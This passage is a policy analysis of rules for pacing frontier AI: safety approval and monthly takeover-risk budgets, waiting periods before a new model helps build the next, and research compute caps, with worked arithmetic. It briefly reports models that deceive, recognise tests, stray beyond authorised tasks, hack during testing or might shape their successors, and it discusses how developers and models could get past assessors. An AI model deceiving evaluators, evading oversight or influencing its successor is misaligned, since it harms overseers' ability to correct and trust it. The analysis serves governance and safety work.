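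This goes further than Anthropic's June *Policy on the AI Exponential*, which asked for legal authority to "block or deter" dangerous deployments, with penalties tied to global revenue. That authority would have covered models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP by companies with more than $500 million in AI revenue or $1 billion in AI research spending. The November version explicitly adds internal training, and blocking that would delay a successor more than blocking deployment would.

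In an earlier essay, Amodei modeled his proposal on the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). AI models would first be tested and audited, and release would be blocked or reversed if a model fell short. But an airliner can't carry passengers until the FAA has certified its design. A power to block release is weaker than that requirement unless the law also makes developers wait for the test results.

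Since August 2, 2026, the European Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose AI models, restrict their access to the EU market and fine their providers, as The Next Web reported that month. Developers don't need its approval in advance, and the AI Act doesn't require outside evaluation, as CSIS notes. A developer shut out of the European market could still use the model in its American offices.

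Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported that the Commission plans to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI as soon as December over the hacks by their AI agents during testing. Some lawyers argue that the AI Act's research exemption covers such testing, The Next Web reported in October. If they are right, a model can help build its successor before the EU has power over it.

| | FRONTIER Act | Amodei's proposal | EU AI Act |
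|---|---|---|---|
| Status | Bill | Outline for legislation | In force |
| Who examines | Licensed private verifiers | Agencies or organisations they license, plus evaluators inside the company | European Commission |
| What officials can stop | Development, release and internal use | Release, internal training and internal deployment | Access to the EU market |
| When they can act | Catastrophic risk is imminent | Risk to the public is unacceptable | After evaluating or investigating a model |
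| Largest fine | $10 million a day for defying an emergency order | Tied to global revenue (June version) | 3% of global turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

For a company with $20 billion in yearly revenue, the EU's maximum fine would be $600 million, which equals 60 days of fines at the FRONTIER Act's top rate. The bill also allows prison sentences of up to ten years for wilful violations, which may concern executives more than either fine.

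None of the three proposals amounts to a full licence for each generation. Amodei's comes closest because it calls for an assessment of each new model and covers training, but it is still only an outline.

### OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra

Companies can also require evidence of safety before releasing their own models. In September 2026, OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Its safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026). The Wall Street Journal had reported that the model was more deceptive and had trouble staying within its authorised tasks.

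OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra about seven weeks later, and Artificial Analysis, an independent tester, ranked it second overall. So a company can reject a finished model on evidence of bad behaviour and still have one of the top-ranked models. OpenAI wrote in November that its stricter requirements are slowing releases.

However, OpenAI set the standard, ran the tests and judged the result, and it could have lowered the standard if a rival had been about to overtake it. The decision was also about release, and a release gate alone wouldn't have kept OpenAI's researchers from using the rejected model in their work on GPT-6.2.

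### A monthly budget for takeover risk

In August, the AI Futures Project proposed a version that limits the risk from a company's whole operation, month by month. The government would appoint several outside assessors with employee-level access. Each would estimate the probability that the company's work over a given period leads to an irreversible AI takeover, in which people permanently lose control. The company's official risk would be a weighted average of these estimates, with the same weights used for every company.

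Suppose the risk limit is 1% a month and three assessors estimate 0.5%, 1% and 3%. If their estimates are weighted 40%, 40% and 20%, the average is 1.2% and the company has to reduce its risk. Changing the weights to 45%, 45% and 10% brings the average just under 1%, so the company can continue. Whoever sets the weights may therefore decide the outcome, which is a good reason to fix them before anyone sees the estimates.

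The Project's example assumes that a takeoff at full speed would carry a 75% risk of takeover, and that this regime could cut it to about 40% while keeping the United States ahead of China. It also assumes three frontier companies and a period of 1.5 years, and arrives at "roughly 1% per month" for each company. It doesn't show the calculation, but one can reconstruct it. Three companies over 18 months make 54 company-months. If each carries the same independent risk r, the chance of getting through all of them is (1 − r)^54. Setting this equal to 60% gives

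r = 1 − 0.6^(1/54) ≈ 0.0094, or about 0.94% a month.

The result depends heavily on the assumed duration of 18 months. If everyone goes at full speed, the Project's hypothetical assessors expect 18 months between AI that fully automates coding and AI that outperforms top experts at virtually every cognitive task. A rule that slows companies down would lengthen that period, so the same monthly limit would allow more risk in total.

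| Companies and duration | Monthly limit that keeps total risk at 40% | Total risk if the limit stays at 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 3 companies, 18 months | 0.94% | 42% |
| 3 companies, 36 months | 0.47% | 66% |
| 5 companies, 18 months | 0.57% | 60% |

If the slowdown doubled the period and every company used its full 1%, the total would be 66%, not far below the 75% without any regime. A regulator would do better to set a total for the whole transition and divide it up as forecasts change. The Project does expect the limit to vary, since early months are probably less dangerous than later ones.

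Even the intended result is alarming. The Project calls the threshold "enormously high" and compares it with the FAA's limit of one in a billion per flight-hour for catastrophic failures in aircraft. The 40% is an estimate of what the United States could achieve alone without falling behind China, and nobody proposes it as a level the public should accept.

### Slowing only what is risky

Approval has an advantage over a fixed 60-day wait, which delays a harmless model as long as a treacherous one. If assessors can tell them apart, the harmless one goes ahead and its benefits arrive sooner, including its help with safety research.

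Requiring evidence of safety also changes what companies want to build. Under a risk limit, a company might choose a method that is ten times less efficient but easier to monitor, because the safer design would let it keep working. A compute cap gives it no reason to do this, and might even push it towards the most efficient method regardless of safety. And if a company catches its model trying to align the next one to itself, it should take that model out of use, which a slower schedule doesn't require.

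A risk limit is also better timed than a constant cap on research compute. According to the AI Futures Project, a constant cap adds most of its delay while capabilities are still fairly low. A risk limit would restrict development most at a later stage, closer to the critical window that Calero wants to lengthen.

### Why assessors might approve dangerous models

This approach requires assessors to measure the risk, and at present they mostly can't. Westover (2026), in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, argues that nobody knows, even in theory, how to make a compelling case that a dangerously capable model is safe. Assessors would have to rely on contested judgements while companies pressed them for approval. Companies would probably continue as before, but with official approval.

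Passing a test may be only weak evidence that a model is safe. Suppose an assessor thinks there is a 20% chance that a model is hiding harmful goals, and will approve it only if that chance falls to 1%. The model passes a test that a trustworthy model would pass 95% of the time and a deceptive one 50% of the time, because deceptive models often recognise the test. The chance that it is deceptive falls only to about 12%. Five such passes would lower it to 1% if the tests were independent, but a model that recognises one test will probably recognise the others.

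Experience can't correct the estimates quickly either. If assessors put a company's risk at 1% a month and the true figure is 3%, there is still a 58% chance that nothing happens in 18 months, which would seem to confirm the assessors' estimate.

Westover's other main objection would hold even if assessors had a "magic box" that perfectly identified dangerous deployments. A company with poor security could still lose its algorithms to thieves, who would ignore the licence. A rule that makes companies stop only when danger is close might also leave too little time to stop. And rivals have little reason to trust a company's promise to stop later, whereas a company that slows down now has already made a sacrifice that shows it is sincere.

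These points count most against a rule that covers only deployment. Under the August proposal, assessors would score a company's whole operation, so they could include theft, although the Project concedes that month-by-month assessments account poorly for such effects. The two posts, both from the same organisation, disagree less than their titles suggest. In August, the Project called a risk threshold its best guess at the ideal system but warned that the threshold needed more preparation. Westover's claim is about "right now", and the recommended stopgaps are blunter limits on new models and research compute.

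Officials could also use the approval process against a company they dislike, because a safety case ends in a judgement call and bias is hard to prove. A compute cap would be harder to misuse this way because it applies to everyone. The secret framework and the sudden recall of Fable 5 make this a practical concern. Strict approval may also favour large companies that can afford the paperwork. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) predicted that critics would accuse Anthropic of trying to lock in its dominance.

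Lifland accepts that contested decisions are unavoidable but still wants the government to have the power to block models, because otherwise companies would weigh the public's risk against their own profit. This power seems right for a model that has already behaved dangerously, but it is much less reassuring as the only safeguard against models that have merely passed their tests. Until assessors can show that their methods catch dangerous models, approval works better in addition to a fixed limit than in place of one, because the limit provides time whatever the assessors conclude, and they can extend the wait when they find a problem.

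### Getting past the assessors

A developer that chooses its own verifier could look for a lenient one. The FRONTIER Act has each company hire its own, subject to rules on conflicts of interest. A verifier can lose its licence if models it approved turn out to be unsafe, but the bill protects it from nearly all lawsuits over catastrophes. Developers could not shop around if a regulator assigned the verifiers, or if every company used the same panel, as in the risk budget.

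A developer could also show the assessors one model and use another. It might call the unapproved model a research prototype, or run it on computers that the assessors don't monitor. Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, points out that developers could use unmonitored computing to get around almost any restriction on AI research, including a delay to internal deployment. Assessors therefore need to know how the developer uses all of its computing, as well as how one model behaves in a test.

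## A waiting period before a new model may help build the next

Under a waiting period on internal use, a developer's researchers may not use a new model to improve future models until a set time after its training ends. They can test it in the meantime, and the company can sell it if no other rule prevents that. Of the rate limits, this one is aimed most directly at succession, because it delays when one generation of models starts work on the next. It depends mainly on the calendar, whereas approval depends on an assessor's judgement, which companies can dispute for months.

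### Nine months, 60 to 90 days, or 14 days

The AI Futures Project published the strictest version in August 2026. It would let companies use an AI model to conduct or assist AI research only after a minimum number of months, "perhaps 9", had passed since the model's training ended. If a nine-month wait took effect on January 1, 2027, researchers would have to go back to models finished by about April 1, 2026. The Project would ideally exempt testing, safety research and monitoring, but would drop the exemptions if they made the rule too complicated or too easy to game.

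Amodei proposed a shorter wait on November 30 as one of his principles for federal legislation. The clause Lifland quotes sets the wait at "perhaps 60 to 90 days initially" and would let a qualified agency lengthen it substantially. The wait would apply only to a frontier model with "significantly greater capabilities" and would rule out only work that enhances the capabilities of future frontier models.

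Amodei wants to prevent what he calls full recursive self-improvement, in which models build their successors without human intervention or understanding. He points out that AI companies have for years used models for mundane jobs, such as speeding up the arithmetic on their chips and writing code to filter data, and he wants a principled line between those jobs and full recursive self-improvement. But a waiting period restricts models by their age, not by the task. It would slow full recursive self-improvement without forbidding it, because a company could still let a 91-day-old model build a successor with no human involved.

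Anthropic has voluntarily adopted a 14-day waiting period, which it announced on November 30. For the first 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, the company won't use it for research aimed at making future models more capable, though safety and security work can still use it (Parekh, 2026, in *AI*). Because the period starts when training ends, the commitment first has an effect when the company next finishes such a model. Amodei calls the voluntary steps experiments and not permanent commitments.

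| | AI Futures Project | Amodei's proposed law | Anthropic's own rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wait | About nine months | 60 to 90 days at first | 14 days |
| Models that must wait | Any AI used in AI research | Frontier models with "significantly greater capabilities" | Models that advance the frontier |
| Work they may not do | Conduct or assist AI research | Enhance future frontier models | Research to make future models more capable |
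| Exceptions | Ideally testing, safety research and monitoring | Work that doesn't enhance capabilities | Safety and security work |
| Status | Proposal | Outline for legislation | Voluntary experiment |

Fourteen days is half the minimum that the EU's code of practice considers appropriate for most evaluations. A wait of 60 to 90 days allows time for a full evaluation and some repairs.

The waiting period also ends on schedule, whatever the testers find, unless someone has the power to extend it. Anthropic can extend its own and has held a model back before. Amodei wrote that the company had "delayed full internal deployment of a frontier model" while it continued testing and strengthened its monitoring, according to CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026).

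A related rule would limit the models used for research by capability instead of age. elifland and romeo call the age rule a lag and the fixed capability limit a freeze. Suppose the best models gain 14 points a year on the Epoch Capabilities Index, as they have recently. Under a nine-month lag, the models used for research stay about 10.5 points behind the newest ones. Under a freeze, they are 14 points behind after one year and 28 after two. The AI Futures Project thinks one country could maintain a freeze alone only if it set the limit fairly high.

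### How far behind the newest model research would fall

Suppose a company finishes a model every 60 days and has to wait 90 days before using each one for research. It finishes model A on day 0, B on day 60 and C on day 120. Researchers may use A from day 90 and B from day 150. So between day 120 and day 150 they work with A while C exists, which puts them two generations behind. From day 150 until the company finishes the next model on day 180, they work with B and are one generation behind.

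On average, research lags by the length of the wait divided by the interval between models, which here is 1.5 generations.

| Wait | A new model every 60 days | A new model every six months |
|---|---|---|
| 14 days | One generation behind for 23% of the time | One behind for 8% of the time |
| 60 days | Always one behind | One behind for a third of the time |
| 90 days | One or two behind | One behind for half the time |
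| Nine months | Four or five behind | One or two behind |

If a new model comes out every six months, a 14-day wait changes very little, because the researchers use the old model for two weeks and the new one for the next 24 weeks.

Using an older model slows research only to the extent that the newer one would have helped more. Suppose each model makes research 50% faster than its predecessor did, but each new model also takes 50% more work to build, so that without any rule a new one arrives every 60 days. With a 90-day wait, researchers have to use the previous model, so the same work takes 1.5 times as long, or 90 days. The newest model finishes its wait just as the company finishes building its successor, so research stays exactly one generation behind.

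The next table gives the interval between models under these assumptions, and for a case where each model makes research only 10% faster and the work grows by 10%.

| Wait | Interval if each model speeds up research by 10% | Interval if by 50% |
|---|---|---|
| None | 60 days | 60 days |
| 14 days | 61 days | 65 days |
| 60 days | 65 days | 80 days |
| 90 days | 68 days | 90 days |
| Nine months | 82 days | 135 days |

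A 90-day wait doesn't add 90 days to each interval, because research continues with older models in the meantime. Longer intervals also reduce the lag as counted in generations. Nine months is four or five generations if a model arrives every 60 days, but only two once the interval has grown to 135 days. (The example assumes that research speed alone sets the pace. If a company is really waiting for chips, a weaker research model costs it less.)

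The wait has a much larger effect when AI contributes more to research, which the AI Futures Project considers an advantage. The rule would restrict companies most when progress was fastest and most dangerous. People who doubt that AI will speed up research much could also accept the rule, because it would have little effect on them if they are right.

After reviewing Anthropic's internal data and interviewing its staff, METR estimated in November that the company was improving its models' ability at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026). METR's researchers believed that help from AI explained much of the speedup. If it explained all of the speedup, and the speedup came in six equal steps over the year, each step would have made progress about 12% faster. This crude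 calculation suggests that the 10% column is the better guide for now, and that a 90-day wait would currently set a company back about a week per model.

Besides slowing development, the waiting period would mean that a model that wanted to sabotage research or shape its successor's goals would have to wait months for the chance, which would give people more time to study it. The AI Futures Project also expects that companies would often release a model to the public before their own researchers could use it on the next one, the reverse of the usual order. Outside users would then find some of its faults before it could influence its successor.

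### What the forecasts predict

Lifland's post gives the AI Futures Project's estimates for Amodei's proposal and Anthropic's measures. The estimates come from the Project's forecasting model of how AI research speeds up as AI does more of it. The model's two milestones are AI that matches the best human researchers and fully automates AI research, and, later, AI that can do nearly all white-collar work.

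| Measure | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| Wait of 60 to 90 days | About 2 months | About 3.5 to 5 months |
| Wait of 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |

The wait delays the later milestone by more than its own length because the delays accumulate. Slower research makes the next model late, so that model also starts helping with research late.

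For the 60-to-90-day wait, the forecast assumes that the rule starts in January 2027 and covers every incremental improvement to a model, an assumption that Lifland calls generous. The forecast simulates the wait as a lag, so researchers at any date get help only from AI as good as the best that existed a set number of months earlier. A real law would let companies use small upgrades immediately, so its effect would be smaller. The 14-day estimate assumes that the wait applies throughout the transition, although Anthropic has promised only an experiment. All the figures are medians from wide distributions, and Lifland stresses how uncertain they are.

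Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, estimated that a 60-day wait would delay superintelligence, an even later milestone, by 126 days, and that a 14-day wait would delay it by 37 days. These results fit Lifland's, but they aren't independent support, because Gould and Bostock used the AI Futures Project's own model. If that model overstates how much research depends on the latest AI, both sets of figures are too high.

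The pretraining delay of at least six weeks seems to be Anthropic's biggest sacrifice, but it gains only two or three days by the same forecasts. The company has moved the run from November to January at the earliest. Amodei said that no specific incident had prompted the delay and that he would extend it if safety progress wasn't satisfactory by January. By contrast, Anthropic's earlier pause in training unreleased models, which lasted several weeks, followed two incidents reported in late July (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*).

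The 14-day wait would achieve several times as much as the six-week pretraining delay, because it would recur with every new model and restrict the research itself. The pretraining delay happens once, and the company's researchers can use that time to improve the data and methods for the postponed run.

Amodei nevertheless calls the delay "very substantial", according to *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026). His reason is that American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Both descriptions can be right. Six weeks is nearly as long as the median lead at the top of the Epoch index, so the delay could make Anthropic lose its position and still barely change when dangerous models arrive. Anthropic is also moving more than 100 additional staff to safety and security work, including some of its most senior capabilities researchers.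 If they stay there, the move could slow the next model more than postponing the run does.

### Getting around the wait

A waiting period limits what people do with a model inside a company, so enforcing it requires records of that use. Dean and Larsen propose in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (2026) that companies log every job that runs on their chips. For internal use of a model, the log would show the user's key, the time, the model, the transcript, whether the output feeds into training, and which AI research jobs the model launched. They designed the log mainly to measure how companies divide their computing, but it would contain most of what an auditor would need to check compliance with a waiting period.

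The wording of Amodei's clause could let small upgrades skip the waiting period. Suppose a regulator decides that "significantly greater" means five points on the Epoch index. At 14 points a year, a company that finishes a model every 60 days gains about 2.3 points each time. If the regulator compares each model with the one before, none has to wait. If it compares each model with the last one that completed its wait, the first two can help build the next model immediately, but the third, about 6.9 points ahead, has to wait. *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (annawang, 2026) uses this second comparison and would penalise a developer that wrongly declared a model exempt.

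To catch small upgrades, an auditor needs a complete list of the versions in internal use and the right to run the same tests on any of them. The usage log shows which versions researchers rely on, so the auditor can start with those. Close cases would still lead to disputes, because the uncertainty interval around a top model's score is wider than the five-point threshold.

A company can also start using a model before it is finished. Training produces checkpoints, which are saved copies of the unfinished model, and one from the final weeks may be nearly as good as the finished model. If the wait starts when training ends, as under Anthropic's rule, researchers could use a late checkpoint before the wait begins. The company could also keep training the model a little longer and never declare it finished. Anthropic's early use of Mythos showed that the risk is realistic.

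annawang's proposal closes this gap by giving every checkpoint its own clock. The developer computes a hash, a short fingerprint of the exact weights, and files it with an auditor. Nobody may use that checkpoint for anything except safety testing until a set number of days later, starting at 10 and possibly rising to 90. Once any checkpoint is substantially more capable than the last model to complete its wait, the whole model family comes under the rule. The developer may continue to train the same weights during the wait. annawang considered blocking that too, but it would encourage companies to submit fewer checkpoints for testing, and better algorithms would pile up unused.

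A company that filed a checkpoint every week under a 10-day rule could always use one that was between 10 and 17 days old. Research would then run a week or two behind training, which is a mild but continuous restriction and close to what the forecasts assume.

To detect early use, the auditor has to fingerprint the weights loaded on the servers and compare the result with the filed hashes. The log alone isn't enough, because a company could run new weights under an old model's name. The same check would catch a company that trained an older, permitted model on the new model's answers, because that training changes the older model's weights and therefore its fingerprint.

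A company that isn't allowed to use its own new model could rent somebody else's. elifland and romeo distinguish lags that apply only inside the developer from "uniform" ones that also cover outside customers. Under a 90-day lag of the first kind, if a developer releases a model 30 days after finishing it, its rivals' researchers can use the model 60 days before its own can. Two companies could even agree to exchange access so that neither has to wait the full period. Amodei's clause seems to prevent this because it restricts the use of the model no matter who uses it, though a seller can't easily tell what its customers are working on.

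The renting company's chip records would not show that it used the model, since the model runs on the seller's chips. The seller's log would record the customer's key, the time and the amount of text, along with the transcript unless the customer had an agreement that the seller keeps no copies. An auditor could look for rival developers among a seller's customers, and check the renting company's invoices and network traffic. A downloaded open-weight model is easier to detect because it runs on the company's own hardware and appears in the company's log.

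The hardest evasion to police is calling capabilities research something else. All the versions leave room for safety work, and much work is useful for both safety and capabilities. For example, an engineer might ask the new model to make a safety test run ten times faster, and the improved code might also speed up reinforcement learning. Ordinary coding raises the same problem. Faster chip arithmetic is one of Amodei's examples of mundane work, but it makes the next training run more efficient, so his clause, read literally, would forbid a new model from helping with it.

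Dean and Larsen count any work with some benefit to capabilities as capabilities research, even if it also helps safety, and they admit they have no precise definition. An auditor would have to read transcripts and follow the links from each session to the jobs it launched. If code from a "safety" session turned up in a pretraining run, the session would have been mislabeled. The AI Futures Project suggests a cruder solution, allowing safety research only on computers whose results the company publishes. Rivals would then benefit from any capabilities work hidden there, so the company would have little reason to hide it.

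Auditors could also check a sample of projects. Dean and Larsen suggest publishing descriptions of perhaps 30 projects that a company has classed as non-capabilities work, chosen at random in proportion to their computing. If 5% of that computing were really capabilities research, a sample of 30 would include at least one such project about 79% of the time. Sampling works for large projects but not for advice from the new model. A researcher could use almost no computing to ask it for a better training method, then test the idea with an older model. Even honest researchers can't forget ideas they get during permitted safety work, and those ideas might influence their capabilities research before the 60 days are over.

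The waiting period needs an exception for emergencies, and annawang proposes a narrow one. An auditor could release one named checkpoint early, but only in response to a specific incident, such as a harmful model that a newly patched one could stop. A public body would then confirm or revoke the auditor's decision.

### Too short, or too convenient

The most common criticism is that the wait is too short. Gould and Bostock conclude that Amodei's proposals wouldn't gain the extra year or two he hoped for, because research would continue with the best model already in use, which is only slightly worse than the new one. Lifland considers the 60-to-90-day wait a good first step and Anthropic's 14 days useful practice, but wants a longer period. Lifland also believes making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, which waits this short can't provide.

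These critics' arithmetic is right, but much of the shortfall comes from the length of the wait, which the agency in Amodei's proposal could increase without a new law. The AI Futures Project's nine-month version shows that a longer wait is at least conceivable. But a longer wait would also make evasion more tempting, because using the newest model instead of the permitted one would bring a larger advantage.

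Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read newsletter on AI, objects in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026) that Anthropic is racing to superintelligence to set an example for others, and that the example is still "woefully inadequate". If rivals copy a 14-day wait and treat it as sufficient, the voluntary rule could make a stronger one harder to pass.

Other critics suspect that the measures serve the company. Anthropic announced them 11 days after a stock-market listing that raised $81 billion, and its shares rose 15.9% on the day of the announcement. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reported the rise alongside mounting criticism of the company from the AI safety community. The rise suggests that investors didn't expect the measures to cost Anthropic much, but it isn't evidence of Amodei's motives. It also doesn't show how investors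 viewed the waiting period alone, because Anthropic announced several measures together.

A better reason for suspicion is that Amodei wants the law to make everyone wait 60 to 90 days, while Anthropic accepts a wait of 14 days for itself. The obvious defence is that a company waiting 90 days alone could fall behind rivals that don't wait at all.

A common wait wouldn't clearly favour the leader either. Suppose the leading company is 90 days ahead of a rival, and only models that advance the frontier have to wait 90 days. The leader's researchers would be using a model that is 90 days old, while the rival could immediately use its newest model, which is about as good. The leader would then lose the advantage of using its best model first. If each company instead had to wait whenever it improved on its own previous model, both would be set back 90 days and the leader would keep its advantage.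 Amodei's clause could mean either, because it doesn't specify what "significantly greater" is measured against.

elifland and romeo compared lags and freezes with a cap on the share of computing that goes to capabilities research. They rate the cap as similarly good or slightly better, but would prefer to have both if politics allowed it. A cap slows research immediately, whereas a lag has its main effect later, when AI does most of the research and the difference between this month's model and last quarter's matters more.

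## A cap on the computing power spent on AI research

A research compute cap limits how much computing power a company may use for capabilities research in a given period. The limit can be set as an amount or as a share of the company's total computing power. Under the cap, the company can train any models it likes and use its newest model to help train them, so the rule doesn't require a definition of a new model or a test score.

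The budget covers all the computing power used for research because final training runs use only about a tenth of it, and the rest goes to experiments, generated data and other work. The one-tenth figure is a rough estimate, but Calero finds some support for it in the accounts of smaller Chinese AI companies. If a rule held back only the final runs, better methods would keep adding to the overhang. Lifland points out that thieves could also steal these methods before they were used.

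Computing power may also explain more of the recent speedup in AI research than it first appears to. METR estimated that AI itself caused 80% of the past year's acceleration at Anthropic. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, replies that when researchers become more productive, their company has a strong reason to give them more computing power for experiments. Allowing for this reduces AI's share to less than half. This result comes from a model of how labour and computing combine, so it is suggestive at best, but it supports a cap on research computing.

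### Three ways to set the budget

In August 2026, the AI Futures Project proposed requiring companies to use at least 70% of their computing power to serve outside customers and at least 25% for safety research whose results they publish, leaving at most 5% for capabilities research. The 70% minimum would let companies keep earning money from their existing models. Raising it to 100% would amount to a pause, which the Project suggests as a stopgap because it needs little preparation.

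The safety minimum would start at around 5% of a company's total computing, low enough to do little harm if companies spent all of it on capabilities. It would rise to 25% once the publication rules worked. Even 5% might be an increase. Anthropic estimated that safety work took about 6% of its research compute in one week of July, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026). If research takes 70% of a company's computing, that is about 4% of the total.

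Dean and Larsen published a simpler version in November. Under their proposal, a company could use at most 15% of its computing power for capabilities research and would move the rest to other uses, such as serving customers and safety research.

Calero prefers a hard cap on each company's yearly research compute set as an absolute amount rather than a share. Below the cap, companies would pay a tax that rises as they approach it. The tax would start only above a certain size, to spare small developers. A separate ceiling on single training runs would stop a company from putting its whole budget into one huge model. Companies could earn a higher cap with an approved safety case, though this brings back the problem that assessors can't yet judge such cases.

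Any plan that increases safety research has to take the chips from customers or from capabilities research. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) works out which option takes less service away from customers. In the baseline, a company uses 50% of its computing for capabilities research, 5% for safety and 45% for customers, and the chance of catastrophe is 75%. Taking chips from customers, mostly early on, lowers the chance to 51%. Allowing cuts to capabilities research as well lowers it by less than one further percentage point, because slower research also makes customers wait longer for better models and for the chips that research would eventually free up.

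The answer reverses when research takes more than about 64% of a company's computing, because a small cut then causes little delay. One frontier company's 2026 accounts show that at least 73% of its compute spending went to uses other than serving paying customers. Gan finds that, on those figures, capabilities research is the cheaper source of chips. The catastrophe figures are assumptions taken from an AI Futures Project example, so the paper is more useful for deciding who should give up chips than for judging how dangerous AI is.

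### From job logs to a public figure

To enforce a share, someone has to know what all of a company's chips are doing. Dean and Larsen propose verified compute allocation disclosures, in which companies regularly publish how they divide their computing and an independent auditor checks the figures. The table shows their illustrative company before and after a slowdown. (The slowdown in their example stops at 20%, slightly looser than the 15% cap.)

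| Use of computing | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Capabilities research | 64% | 19% |
| Customer traffic that the company later trains on | 2% | 1% |
| Other service to customers | 19% | 51% |
| Filters that check for misuse | 4% | 11% |
| Safety and other non-capabilities research | 4% | 11% |
| Idle | 7% | 7% |

The company starts with the same log of every job that would help to enforce a waiting period. For the cap, the log also records chip-hours and, for each research job, the owner, the code, the data and any AI agent that started it.

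Chips differ in speed, so the company then converts their hours into a common unit, such as hours on an Nvidia H100. Suppose it has 15,000 new chips and 85,000 old ones, and each new chip does the work of 2.5 old ones. If research gets all the new chips, it uses 15% of the chips but 31% of the computing power. The company therefore has to publish its conversion ratios. Calero would count the operations themselves, including those in failed runs, so if a developer trained ten models and kept one, all ten would count.

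Next, AI classifiers and human reviewers sort the jobs. Capabilities research includes experiments on algorithms and data, making or filtering training data, training more capable models, and running models internally to help with any of this. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, accept that no definition will exactly match what improves a model. They would rather count some harmless work as capabilities research than miss work that speeds up progress, and they are less concerned about how auditors classify jobs that use very little computing power.

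The simplest definition would count everything a company does. Westover and Sheffield want to exempt safety work and product development, because companies could then spend their remaining computing on safety, and because outside access to models spreads power and information. They would consider dropping these exemptions if it proves too hard to judge what qualifies. But under a strict definition, a safety project with some benefit to capabilities would count toward the 15%, so it would have to compete for chips with projects that the company expects to improve its next model.

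The company also has to estimate its idle computing: spare chips, downtime, and new racks that haven't started work. This category is only 7% of the total, but a company at the 15% cap that secretly used its idle chips for research would increase its research compute by almost half.

Dean and Larsen suggest publishing the results every two weeks, along with the method, an estimated error rate and any discrepancies the auditor couldn't resolve. At first the disclosure would be part of the safety framework that California's SB 53 requires. Later it would be made in financial filings or under a new law, where a false figure would bring real liability. This should make executives check their staff's numbers carefully, but executives could still lie, or their employees could deceive them.

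According to Lifland, the auditor must establish that the chips it can see are doing what the company claims and that there are no others. Dean and Larsen don't think their basic method would withstand a company determined to cheat, but they believe auditors could limit the error to about 6% with extra measures. If that means six percentage points of total computing, a company that reports using 15% for research might really be using 21%, which is 40% more than the rule allows. If it means 6% of the reported figure, the true share would be at most 15.9%.

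Companies have begun to publish some of this information. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* lists compute allocation as one of three measures that the company wants outside evaluators to monitor. Rough shares of compute probably reveal little to a rival. Descriptions of individual projects are more sensitive, and Dean and Larsen want companies to publish a random sample of them. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence behind the main conclusions of METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), saying it could help other developers.

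### What a 15% cap would gain

Dean and Larsen roughly estimate that a 15% cap starting in January 2027 would delay the intelligence explosion, a period of very rapid progress driven by AI doing AI research, by about a year. They think a year is most likely too short to prevent an AI takeover, and would use it to prepare a more durable regime.

Cutting capabilities research from 64% to 15% of computing is a 4.3-fold reduction, but research doesn't become 4.3 times slower, because researchers drop their least promising experiments first. Gan uses the equation

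pace of progress = φ × (x × K)^ε

where K is the company's total computing, x is the share for capabilities research, and φ reflects how much the best current model speeds up research. The exponent ε is set at 0.5, so halving research compute cuts the pace to about 71%. A 4.3-fold reduction cuts it to 48%. Tadepalli's model has an exponent of 0.45, which gives 52%. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, estimates that 3.5 times as much computing makes research about 1.9 times as fast, which implies an exponent of 0.51. These are modelling assumptions rather than measurements, but they all suggest that the cap would roughly halve the pace.

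The cap lowers research compute at first, but the amount then grows with the company's total computing because the limit is 15% of that total. If the company has 100 units of computing when the cap begins and its total doubles every ten months, it can use 15 units for research at first and 30 units ten months later.

| Months after the cap begins | Total computing | Research compute at 15% | Research compute at 64% | Share that would hold research at 15 units |
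|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 15 | 64 | 15% |
| 10 | 200 | 30 | 128 | 7.5% |
| 21 | 429 | 64 | 274 | 3.5% |
| 30 | 800 | 120 | 512 | 1.9% |

After about 21 months, the company has as much research compute as it had before the cap. The cap still restricts it, since it would otherwise have 4.3 times more. But in Gan's equation, a permanent 15% cap can delay the company by at most those 21 months, because from then on it has the research compute it would have had 21 months earlier without the cap. It therefore follows the same path with a delay of 21 months, minus whatever progress it made in the meantime.

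With an exponent of 0.5, the equation gives these delays:

| Time to a milestone without the cap | Delay if computing doubles every ten months | Delay if computing quadruples every year |
|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 9 months | 7 months |
| 18 months | 12 months | 9 months |
| 36 months | 16 months | 11 months |
| Any length | Less than 21 months | Less than 13 months |

A one-year delay is therefore plausible for a milestone 18 months away, but only if computing grows more slowly than recent spending. Josh You estimates in *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* that OpenAI's spending is tripling each year. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. Computing may grow at a different rate from spending because prices change, and spending may not keep growing this fast. But a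 company that moves half its chips to serving paying customers will have more revenue to buy chips, so the cap's effect could fade sooner.

A regulator can prevent the erosion by lowering the share on a schedule or by fixing an amount, as Calero proposes. A minimum, however, erodes if it is set as a fixed amount. In 2023, OpenAI pledged 20% of the computing power it had secured by then to safety research, spread over four years. If the company's computing power tripled every year, that amount would be less than 1% of its total after three years. It therefore makes sense to set a cap on capabilities research as an amount and a minimum for safety research as a share.

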